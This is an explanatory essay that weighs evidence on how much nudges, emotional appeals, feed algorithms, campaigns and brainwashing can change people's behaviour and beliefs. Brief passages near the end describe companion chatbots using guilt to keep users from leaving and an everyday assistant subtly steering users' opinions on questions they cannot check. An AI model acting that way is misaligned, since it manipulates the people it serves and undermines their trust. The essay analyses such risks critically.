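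*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided much of the publication problem by using every trial from two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which are teams that test nudges for governments. It compared these 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. The academic nudges raised take-up, the share of people doing what the nudge encouraged, by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the government ones raised it by 1.4.

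### Why the estimates differ so much

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the 7.3-point gap between the two sets of trials, or about five points, to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges themselves. Government units mostly simplified letters, sent reminders or told people what others do. The comparison leaves out default changes.

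That omission helps explain why Mertens and colleagues got a d as high as 0.43. In the academic trials, nudges increased the behavior they encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, or 33.4%, which implies that about 26% of people were already doing it. From that base, the increase is a d of roughly 0.2, about half of what Mertens and colleagues found. In the government trials, the increase was 1.4 points, or 8%, from a base of about 17.5%, which is a d of roughly 0.04 or 0.05. This is close to the corrected average in Maier and colleagues, although the match is partly luck because the two sets of studies contain different nudges.

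The choice of unit can also make one result look large or small. Collins's *How big is the effect of a nudge?* describes a trial of web messages asking people to register. The best message got about 30% more sign-ups than the control, but that was fewer than one extra sign-up per 1,000 people who saw it, and d was 0.05. A cafeteria study in the data pooled by Mertens and colleagues has a d of 3.08 for serving larger portions. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), d is so high because many customers finished their plates and got identical scores, which shrank the spread that d divides by. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, d was about 0.80.

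Some critics think the average was not worth computing. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, points to a study in the same collection. Its 750 participants imagined ordering in a restaurant, and the nudge moved their choices the wrong way (d = -0.24). An average of that study and the cafeteria study describes neither. Replication Index adds that the corrected averages near zero depend on an assumption that true effects are spread evenly around their mean. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, this assumption implies that a great many negative ones went unpublished. The data would fit equally well if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a lot. A method that doesn't assume an even spread gives an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.60.

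That last figure isn't a good reason to expect the next nudge to work, because an average of positive results is always positive. The point about variation is stronger, and variation matters more for hacking than the average does. A government choosing a policy in advance needs to know what a typical nudge will do, but a company that can try fifty versions of a page on its visitors can keep whichever works best. The company then has the same selection problem as the journals, on a smaller scale. The version that wins a small test probably benefited from chance, so the company will overrate it unless it tests that version again on new visitors.

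More data hasn't settled the size of the average effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect is 0.27. One method of correcting for publication bias changes it to 0.29, and another reduces it to 0.004, though methods of the second kind can overcorrect. For reminders and letters sent by governments, the most trustworthy figure is the 1.4 percentage points from the nudge-unit trials, because nobody selected those trials for their results.

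### Using a bias on one person

An operator who wants to use a bias on a particular person has to know which way it will push them, and group experiments show only the usual direction. Tversky and Kahneman say that prospect theory doesn't fit everyone, and that in one of their problems it predicts a shift in the group's choices but not that each person will reverse theirs. The operator could try to learn the direction for one person by watching how they respond over many choices, which a machine might do.

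A bias also has to be strong enough to outweigh a person's other reasons. Anchors move estimates a great deal when people don't know the answer, and Klein and colleagues suspect that their samples differed partly because some people knew more than others about Mount Everest or Chicago. An anchor would hardly change a mountaineer's estimate about Everest. Similarly, Conti and colleagues report that the effect of a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted the option. Telling people about the nudge makes no difference, so it needn't be secret. A bias is therefore strongest when a person knows or cares little, and it will seldom lead her to choose something she firmly opposes.

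Then there is the question of whether the effect lasts when the choice matters and comes round again. Real money doesn't abolish these mistakes. In another problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That pair is $10 better whether they win or lose. A different group made much the same choices in a modified version with real payoffs. But when Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined odds and amounts for each pair, all 86 chose the better one. This way of influencing people therefore fails once they add up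 the options, with a friend's help or a calculator.

Repetition has mixed effects. Conti and colleagues cite reports that tell households about their energy use. After the reports stop, their effect fades slowly, by 10 to 20 percent a year. A default needs no repetition because it lasts until the person changes it. There is less evidence on what happens when someone meets the same trick every day and has a reason to resist it. The effects of emotional appeals may also persist differently from the effects in these experiments, where the choices were mostly unemotional.

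An effect as small as the nudge units' 1.4 percentage points can be too weak to notice in any one person, yet close to certain to show up in the total for a large population. Suppose a government sends ten million people a letter that raises the share who sign up for something from 17.5% to 18.9%. It gains 140,000 sign-ups. If people decide independently, chance would typically move the total by only about 1,200 either way (the square root of 10,000,000 × 0.175 × 0.825), so the gain is more than a hundred times the chance variation. The gain grows in proportion to the number of people, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

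The letter raised a recipient's chance of signing up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, so the sender must write to about 71 people to gain one extra signup. A recipient who signs up would probably have done so without the letter. Of every 1,000 recipients, 189 sign up. Assuming the letter put nobody off, 175 of them would have signed up anyway, and it made the difference for the other 14. If the sender could identify those 14 beforehand, he would have almost complete control over this one decision for each of them, but the trial shows only how many such people there are, not who they are.

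## How far can people be moved through their emotions?

Reminder letters and default options stir little emotion in most people, whereas Harari's warnings mostly concern stronger feelings. He told Thompson that a democracy could become an "emotional puppet show" if it keeps trusting people's choices as though nobody could manipulate them. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom reports that he said on The Ezra Klein Show in 2026 that the algorithms of Facebook, X and TikTok had analysed the behaviour of billions of people and found by trial that fear, anger, hatred and greed are the best emotions for keeping users scrolling and commenting.

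That claim is about attention. Holding a person's attention, changing what she feels and changing what she believes are three different effects. She can read a furious post to the end without getting angry, or get angry without changing her opinions. Few experiments measure all three effects, so people often repeat a result about one as if it were about another.

### Three routes from emotion to behaviour

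Emotion can affect behaviour by directing attention, and bad news seems to attract more attention than good news. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of research on negativity, reports that viewers in different countries have stronger physical reactions to negative news than to positive news. The best evidence that this changes what people do comes from Upworthy, a website known for click-bait. Between 2013 and 2015, its editors wrote several headlines for each story and showed them to visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, covering about 205 million headline views. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

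The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or one extra click for every 3,100 times the headline appears. As with the government letters, that adds up over a large audience, but an editor can infer little about any one story from the word. Of the four headlines Upworthy tried on a story about children and cartoons, the most successful (1.10%) and the least successful (0.66%) each contained one negative word. Click rates also fell over the years, and Robertson and colleagues suspect that the style worked best while it was new.

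A feeling can also affect an unrelated judgement. For *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983), Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore had interviewers telephone people on sunny and rainy days and ask how satisfied they were with their lives. People were less satisfied when it rained, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. Once they noticed a likely source of their gloom, they apparently stopped treating it as evidence about their lives. This became a textbook example, but *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (2013), by Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless, examined survey answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. Rain may be too weak a cause, and stronger feelings such as rage or grief might still affect unrelated judgements. But if Schwarz and Clore were right about how the effect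 works, it depends on people not noticing where the feeling came from.

The third route is reward. People repeat what has felt good, and they can be very persistent when the reward comes irregularly, as it does from a gambling machine. In 1956, Donald Lewis and Carl Duncan tested this with students and a slot machine that paid some of them on every pull and others on only some pulls. The machine then stopped paying, and the students could leave whenever they liked. In general, those who had won less often kept pulling the lever for longer. A player who has won every time notices at once that the machine has stopped paying, but one who is used to losing can't tell this from a run of bad luck.

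A social media feed also rewards people irregularly, since most posts are dull but the next one may not be. The comparison is plausible, but a few minutes with a slot machine can't show how much of anyone's scrolling is explained by irregular rewards. Harris went further in the conversation with Thompson, comparing YouTube to a chess computer playing against the viewer's mind and saying that its recommendations account for 70% of what people watch. That figure doesn't show how much they would have watched without recommendations, so we can't use it to measure the recommendations' influence.

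### Frightening people on purpose

Health campaigners have long tried to frighten people, usually with good intentions. They use fear appeals, which are messages that warn of a danger to change people's behaviour, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. Specialists have argued for decades about whether these messages work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Critics think frightened people become defensive and stop listening.

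*Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, found that fear appeals generally change attitudes, intentions and behaviour. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a study of vaccination messages, fear seems to work better when the message asks people to do something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when it asks them to keep up a habit. An earlier meta-analysis by Witte and Allen found that fear changes behaviour at least when people believe they can protect themselves. Anyone who wants to use fear to produce a particular act therefore has to present the act as protection from the threat, and the frightened person has to believe that it will work.

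Appeals to fear can also backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to make the risks of refusing vaccines vivid. The pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

The effect is also weaker on what people do than on what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found bigger effects on people's attitudes and on how they sought and processed information than on their intentions. Only one study, by Sato and Takasaki, counted actual vaccinations. It found that people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine after seeing a flipchart with a fear appeal than after seeing one without.

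One explanation is that fear seldom causes an action directly. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* describes an account by Roy Baumeister and colleagues in which emotion mostly helps people learn what to do next time. For example, a driver who has scared himself by overtaking on a bend resolves not to do it again. Schwarz and Clore likewise hold that an emotion's direct effects are "more mental than behavioral", and that we can't predict from fear alone whether someone will sell his shares or start running. On this view, it is easier to frighten people than to control what they do as a result.

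### Moods that spread between friends

A platform could also try to change people's moods without sending them any message of its own, by choosing which of their friends' posts they see. Facebook tried this on 689,003 users for one week in January 2012, as Kramer, Guillory and Hancock describe in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each time a user viewed the feed, a post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Comparison groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Facebook treated users' agreement to its general data policy as consent. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that this may not have been fully consistent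 with the principles of informed consent.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and used negative words very slightly more often. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effects had an effect size (d) of 0.02, about half the already tiny effect of the government nudges.

The researchers measured this tiny effect in people's words and inferred their feelings from those words. Kramer and colleagues argue that people weren't simply copying their friends, because hiding negative posts also made them write more positive words. But someone whose friends all seem miserable might keep good news to herself out of tact, and her updates would look the same as if she had become sadder. The treatment was also too mild to set an upper limit on what a platform could do, since it lasted a week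 and users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

Moods may also spread beyond the people a platform targets. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain as a natural experiment on millions of Facebook users. Rain changed the emotional content of people's status messages and those of their friends in cities where it was dry. For each person the rain affected directly, it changed the emotional expression of about one to two others. By that estimate, counting only the people in the rain would miss half to two thirds of those affected.

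### Do fear, anger, hatred and greed hold attention?

The Upworthy headlines give Harari's list only weak support. Sad words raised clicks, fearful and joyful words lowered them, and the result for angry words was inconclusive. But clicking is private, and people may behave differently when others are watching. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found what its title describes. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share than what to read.

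Anger and hatred had more effect on Twitter, as X was then called. Its algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

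The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets the gap in anger was 0.75. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anxiety and sadness, by a little over 0.2 each. But the algorithm did not rely only on dark emotions. Its tweets made readers feel slightly happier, by 0.12, and raised their anxiety by the same amount. Milli and colleagues didn't measure greed, which is on Harari's list. The list omits sadness, which raised clicks, and guilt, which some companion chatbots use to keep people from leaving.

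Twitter's internal tests showed that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. The ranking changes many things about a feed at once, so this result doesn't show whether anger keeps them there. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment meant to isolate the effect of hostility by altering the feeds of 1,256 American X users for a week in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts in their feed expressing contempt for political opponents, support for political violence and similar attitudes. The extension then moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

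The 2024 preprint reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. It also finds that hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts as a whole drew more than other posts. The results differ in the final paper, published in Science in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. Hostility may have been holding their attention, but the extension also pushed political posts out of sight, and seeing less politics might by itself have made X less absorbing.

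Attention is also a poor guide to what people want. In Milli and colleagues' survey, users valued the algorithm's political tweets less than the political tweets in their chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. They were giving time to something they would rather not have wanted, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict but in a far milder way. When the researchers built a feed from the tweets that each user said they wanted, it contained less anger and more happiness than the algorithm's feed. It also contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and about as much hostility towards that side.

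### From a hostile feed to a changed mind

Milli and colleagues asked people immediately after each tweet how it made them feel. The tweets the algorithm selected made them angrier by 0.27 standard deviations and worsened their view of their political opponents by 0.17. Piccardi and colleagues asked some of their questions inside the feed and others the day after the experiment ended. The table gives the difference between each treated group and its own comparison group, on scales from 0 to 100.

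| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, in the feed | -5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | -3.68 | +4.38 |
| Warmth towards the other party's supporters, in the feed | +3.24 | -2.56 |
| The same warmth, the day after | +2.11 | -2.48 |

The final survey detected no lasting effect on anger or sadness, but the change in warmth remained. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of growth in dislike between American parties, which makes two points sound like a lot, but that dislike grows by well under one point a year. The estimates are also rough, with a margin of error around the 2.11 from 0.15 to 4.06. About three quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. The posts were in plain view and only their selection was hidden, which makes this a more believable kind of hidden influence than the flag in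 the corner of a photograph.

Warmth towards a group is a feeling, even if it lasts longer than a mood, so none of this shows that anyone's beliefs changed. The final version of the paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, also claims only a change in feeling.

An earlier experiment, reported by Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent less time on both platforms, so the ranking had been holding their attention. But neither their dislike of the other party nor their political attitudes changed significantly. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) presents Piccardi and colleagues' result as contradicting this one and notes that Meta,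 which owns both platforms, took part in and funded the earlier research.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams changed different things. Facebook's chronological feed reduced the uncivil content people saw but increased the political content, and those changes could offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only people's exposure to hostile posts, cutting it by 91%. They also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, ran the study during an election campaign, and measured the result after one week instead of three months. A two-point effect under those conditions is compatible with an effect too small to detect among ordinary Facebook users.

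Both experiments also miss the effects of ranking on a whole platform. If angry posts get more readers, people may learn to write angrier posts, which then fill even a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that the algorithm also influences whom people follow, so it still affects their chronological feed after they turn it off.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions, for example on the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Those who moved the other way showed no comparable shift. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving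 the algorithmic feed. That could explain why turning off the ranking on Facebook changed so little. Neither move significantly affected how much people disliked the other party, so the accounts they had started following may have persuaded them in a more ordinary way, by giving them different news and arguments to read.

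## Why is it usually hard to change people's minds?

Ordinary news and argument usually fail to persuade people. When researchers measure the effects of political campaigns and advertising, they often find effects close to zero. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks we should expect this. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence, which is nearly the opposite of Harari's claim.

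### How people check what they hear

Mercier's argument develops an idea from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a paper he co-wrote. Epistemic vigilance is a set of mental mechanisms that guard people against false information from others. The paper compares it to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they still loosely watch where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and take more care when someone is walking erratically.

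People check both the source and the content of what they are told. A reliable source has to be competent, so that she knows the truth, and benevolent, so that she is willing to share it. Someone may trust Joan about Japanese prints, for example, but not when she is selling one. To check the content, people compare it with what they already believe. By the age of two, children often correct statements they think are false, and by four they expect a dishonest person to give them false information. *How Gullible Are We* (Mercier, 2017) reviewed the experimental evidence and judged that these mechanisms work well. But they have limits. Sperber and colleagues report that people judge a stranger's trustworthiness after seeing a face for a tenth of a second, and that they are bad at telling from someone's manner whether he is lying.

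In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people automatically believe what they hear and need effort to reject it. He based this on experiments in which he showed people statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and told them a moment later whether each was true or false. People who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that people couldn't conclude anything from learning that a Monishna isn't a star, so they had no reason to make the effort. When Hasson and colleagues used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. The dispute continues, and *Belief*, a philosophical paper, defends Gilbert's side by pointing out that people go on to reason from information they took in while distracted.

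In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier expects someone who is too tired or confused to think to become more stubborn rather than more gullible, because she will fall back on what she already believes. In his view, people go wrong more often by rejecting truths than by accepting falsehoods. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people who refuse vaccines or think an election was stolen have all heard the accurate version and rejected it. But these people have also accepted a falsehood, so their cases can't show which mistake is more common.

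Checking new claims against old beliefs also protects those beliefs even when they are false, so the false stories sent to Harari's two neighbours would pass the check if they fit what each neighbour already believed. Mercier can answer that such stories don't change anyone's mind. He estimates that fake news makes up at most 2% or 3% of what circulates on social networks, and says most of its readers already hold extreme views.

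### The argument from evolution

Mercier also makes an evolutionary argument, which he credits to Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listening did animals more harm than good, they would evolve to stop listening, just as cave-dwelling animals can lose their sight. Humans take in far more information from one another than other apes do, so listening must have benefited them, and it could have done so only if they were fairly good at ignoring bad messages. Mercier compares humans to omnivores such as rats, which will try almost anything that looks edible and therefore have to learn what to avoid, unlike koalas, which eat only eucalyptus leaves.

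The argument's weakness is that listening only has to benefit people on average. Suppose someone hears 100 messages. Ninety-nine are true and each benefits her by 1 unit, while one is a lie that harms her by 50. She is still 49 units ahead, so natural selection won't make her stop listening, and the liar does very well. The argument shows that people can't have evolved to believe everything, but it doesn't rule out rare, ruinous deceptions. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* similarly concludes that people are less gullible than they're reputed to be, but that it doesn't follow that deception is rare or unsuccessful.

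People also evolved in small groups, where they would usually meet a speaker again. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, compared modern media to nacho-cheese Doritos, which food scientists designed for appetites that evolved before such food existed. Mercier agreed that there is a mismatch but thought it modest, since even overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. His reply partly supports the opposing view, because people become overweight by eating slightly too much every day. Small errors in belief might build up similarly unless something corrects them.

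### What campaigns and advertisers achieve

Field experiments provide more direct evidence. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 40 experiments on American campaigns and added nine new ones. Its best estimate is that mail, phone calls and doorstep visits have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. From the earlier experiments, Kalla and Broockman guess that contact in the last two months persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. With the nine new experiments included, the estimate for personal contact is 0.58 percentage points, with a confidence interval of -0.50 to 1.66.

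Campaigns do persuade people months before an election, but the effect fades. The table gives approximate changes in support, in percentage points, from four studies.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | +3.0 | -0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television, governor | +5.4 | -0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio senator | +5.9 | -0.2 | -0.8 |
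| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | +5.8 | +1.9 | not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. Kalla and Broockman think an early message can raise something voters haven't yet considered. By election day, voters have heard the main points from all sides, and most follow their party. The experiments assigned individual voters at random, so a rival campaign couldn't have cancelled out the effect by replying only to the people who got the message.

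Persuasion works better when there is no party label to follow. As with anchors, people move furthest when they have little else to go on. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, canvassing raised support for one candidate by about 11 points a week later. Campaigns can also look for persuadable voters by trial and error. The organisation that did the canvassing used early experiments in Ohio to find groups that responded, then concentrated on them. Its presidential canvassing there seems to have gained 2.75 points. However, this estimate doesn't come from a randomised comparison, and Kalla and Broockman warn that it may be a fluke.

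Even if the average effect is small, a few messages could work very well on the right audience. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for such messages during the 2016 presidential race. In 59 experiments, they showed 49 campaign advertisements to 34,000 Americans. An advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats responded about as much as Republicans. The largest effect in any week was 0.43 points, according to the paper's *Errata*, but the results varied no more than would be expected by chance in samples of that size. This suggests that the professionals who made these advertisements had not found a way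 to make one far more persuasive than the rest.

Those participants had agreed to watch. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements in a real election. People saw the ads more than 1.1 million times, but the study found only a small effect on the vote.

Companies selling ordinary products do little better. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) studied 288 brands. More than 80% were losing money on the last dollar they spent on television advertising, and only a third made a profit on their advertising as a whole. An advertisement can still sell something while losing money, for instance if it brings in 60 cents of profit for each dollar it costs. But these firms had good reason to find out what worked, and most still spent too much.

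### Attempts at mind control

Threats and exhaustion can make people act against their own judgement without changing it. During the Korean War, captors tortured American prisoners and deprived them of sleep, which many Americans later saw as an attempt to brainwash the prisoners into communism. After the war, 23 prisoners chose to go to China instead of returning home. In the Reason essay, Mercier calculates a success rate of half a percent, out of about 4,400 captives, and doubts that even these 23 were converts. He suggests they chose China because they had collaborated in the camps to gain favours and expected courts martial at home, where one returning prisoner was sentenced to ten years. This is a guess about their motives, but a plausible one.

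The fear of brainwashing helped inspire MKUltra, a secret CIA programme that began in 1953 and lasted about two decades. Its researchers looked for drugs and techniques to control behaviour or extract the truth, and they gave LSD to people without telling them. They were trying to hack people in the strong sense, with plenty of money and few scruples. They harmed many of their subjects but are not known to have found a method of making someone believe or do what the agency chose. The record is incomplete because the CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973, but a method that worked would have been hard to keep hidden for fifty years.

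In the 1950s people feared that flashing the words "drink Coke" on a cinema screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, would make the audience go out and buy one. Mercier says that the early experiments were made up and that later, real ones found no meaningful influence on behaviour. He adds that interrogators get more out of suspects by building trust and talking with them than by wearing them down. This is less reassuring than the rest of his argument, because chatbots might also be good at building trust and talking.

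### When persuasion succeeds

Fraudsters can prosper even though nearly everyone ignores them. If one writes to a million strangers and 99.99% of them see through him, he still has 100 victims. In a romance scam, he may spend months sending affectionate messages before mentioning money, and he often asks the victim to hide the relationship from relatives who might object.

Groups accused of brainwashing also persuade only a minority of potential recruits. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied about a thousand people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Roughly nine in ten didn't join, and most of those who did left within about two years. People who stay in a closed group hear few objections to its beliefs. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes one group that doesn't welcome dissenters and makes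 it hard even for a neutral observer to attend its public meetings. Its members may still be checking each new claim against their beliefs and against people they trust, even though they seem to have dropped their usual vigilance, but these checks no longer help because the group has shaped the beliefs and chosen the people.

Honest conversation can also have lasting effects, without any isolation. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen without judging and invite voters to talk about their own experiences. In Miami, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to relate it to the experience of transgender people. A conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months. In their later experiments on attitudes to immigrants, published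 in 2020, conversations using only arguments had no detectable effect. Conversations in which canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories had a small effect (d = 0.08) that lasted at least four months.

### What a tireless conversational system could change

Mercier accepts that long personal conversations can change minds but finds it hard to imagine anyone holding enough of them. Canvassers would need about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 years of full-time work, to spend ten minutes with each of ten million voters, not counting the walk between houses. A chatbot could hold these conversations cheaply within days. It can also answer a person's objections, which a leaflet can't. Mercier says that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them. At the time of the interview, Mercier still wasn't worried about AI, though he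 said he knew little about language models. In some experiments since then, conversations with AI have moved opinions much further than these campaigns did.

Mercier's main reason for not worrying was that attention is scarce. Even a persuasive article has no effect if nobody reads it, and strangers can ignore a chatbot that approaches them, like any other advertisement. Scarce attention is much less of an obstacle for an assistant that people consult every day, because the operator already has a user's attention when she asks, for example, which party has the better tax policy.

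Daily use could also weaken people's distrust of strangers. An assistant that has been right about recipes and tax forms for a year has a good record of competence, which isn't evidence that the company behind it is benevolent. But Sperber and colleagues note that people often rely on a general impression of trustworthiness because judging each topic separately takes effort. Harkness (2020), in a review of Mercier's book, observes that people learn whom to trust partly by finding out when they were wrong. Someone whom an assistant steers slightly, on questions she can't check, may never find out. Journalists or rival companies might notice the steering if they compared the assistant's answers to many people, and the damage to the company's reputation would then give it a reason to stop.

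Rival messages are harder to overcome. A chatbot can't remove party labels or stop a user's brother from arguing with her at dinner, and people on the other side can run chatbots too. A claim that contradicts her beliefs also doesn't become more plausible to her because it was cheap to produce. The situation is different for someone who has largely stopped listening to anyone else. If one system is her main source of news, advice and company, it also influences the beliefs she checks its next claim against, much as a closed group does for its members. Even then, its influence may not spread far beyond her. Mercier points out that people often pass on whatever convinced them, and an argument made to fit one person may not convince her friends.

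## Can a machine know people better than they know themselves?

Tailoring an argument to one person requires knowing something about them, and Harari expects machines to know a great deal, including things people haven't yet discovered about themselves. He told Thompson that he realised at 21 that he was gay and has wondered ever since how he missed it for so long. He said an algorithm could have revealed this to him at 14 just by tracking his eyes when a man and a woman in swimsuits appeared on television.

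He may well be right about that. But he chose the example because his self-knowledge had failed so badly, so it can't show how often a machine would know people better than they know themselves. That depends on how much people usually know about themselves and how much a machine can find out.

### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which interviewers in a shop showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, perhaps because they were used to looking at everything before choosing. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

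In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to make students think of Tide. Across eight such cues, the word pairs raised the average share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had thought of Tide, students said that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

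Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an outsider would, by looking for a plausible cause, so they are right only when the real cause is obvious. To test this, the researchers had students read a sad passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who read it said it had made the passage more moving. Students who hadn't read it predicted, to almost the same degree, that it would.

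These results support Harari less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They also admit they were no better than their subjects at predicting which details would matter, so the outsiders didn't know people better than the people knew themselves. And someone choosing between identical stockings has no good reason to prefer any of them, so a trivial influence can determine the choice. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 reply to sceptical readings of the stocking study, adds that people can be aware of the process of deciding without knowing what caused it. A shopper may know that she compared the four pairs and liked the last one best, without knowing that its position made her like it.

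### Choices that people didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had never made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed over the chosen picture and asked for reasons. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other face instead.

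People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including later reports of having noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Swaps between faces that looked quite different were no easier to spot. Many people then justified choosing the face in their hand. Someone who had picked a blonde might explain that he chose the woman in the photograph he was holding for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

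People can notice a swap without mentioning it, though. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two computer versions of the experiment, with 64 people in total, in which the program swapped 8 of 30 choices. People reported 56% of the swaps when the pictures were colour photographs and 60% when they were faces. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs. From the answers, they estimated that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the swap was part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened at swapped pictures, a sign of surprise, even when they said nothing.

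That estimate comes mostly from the colour photographs, where people later identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. With faces, which Johansson and colleagues used, they identified only 29%, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. Many people probably do miss it when one stranger's face is swapped for another, but they are harder to fool about things they know or care about. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites one experiment in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which people caught almost every altered answer about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

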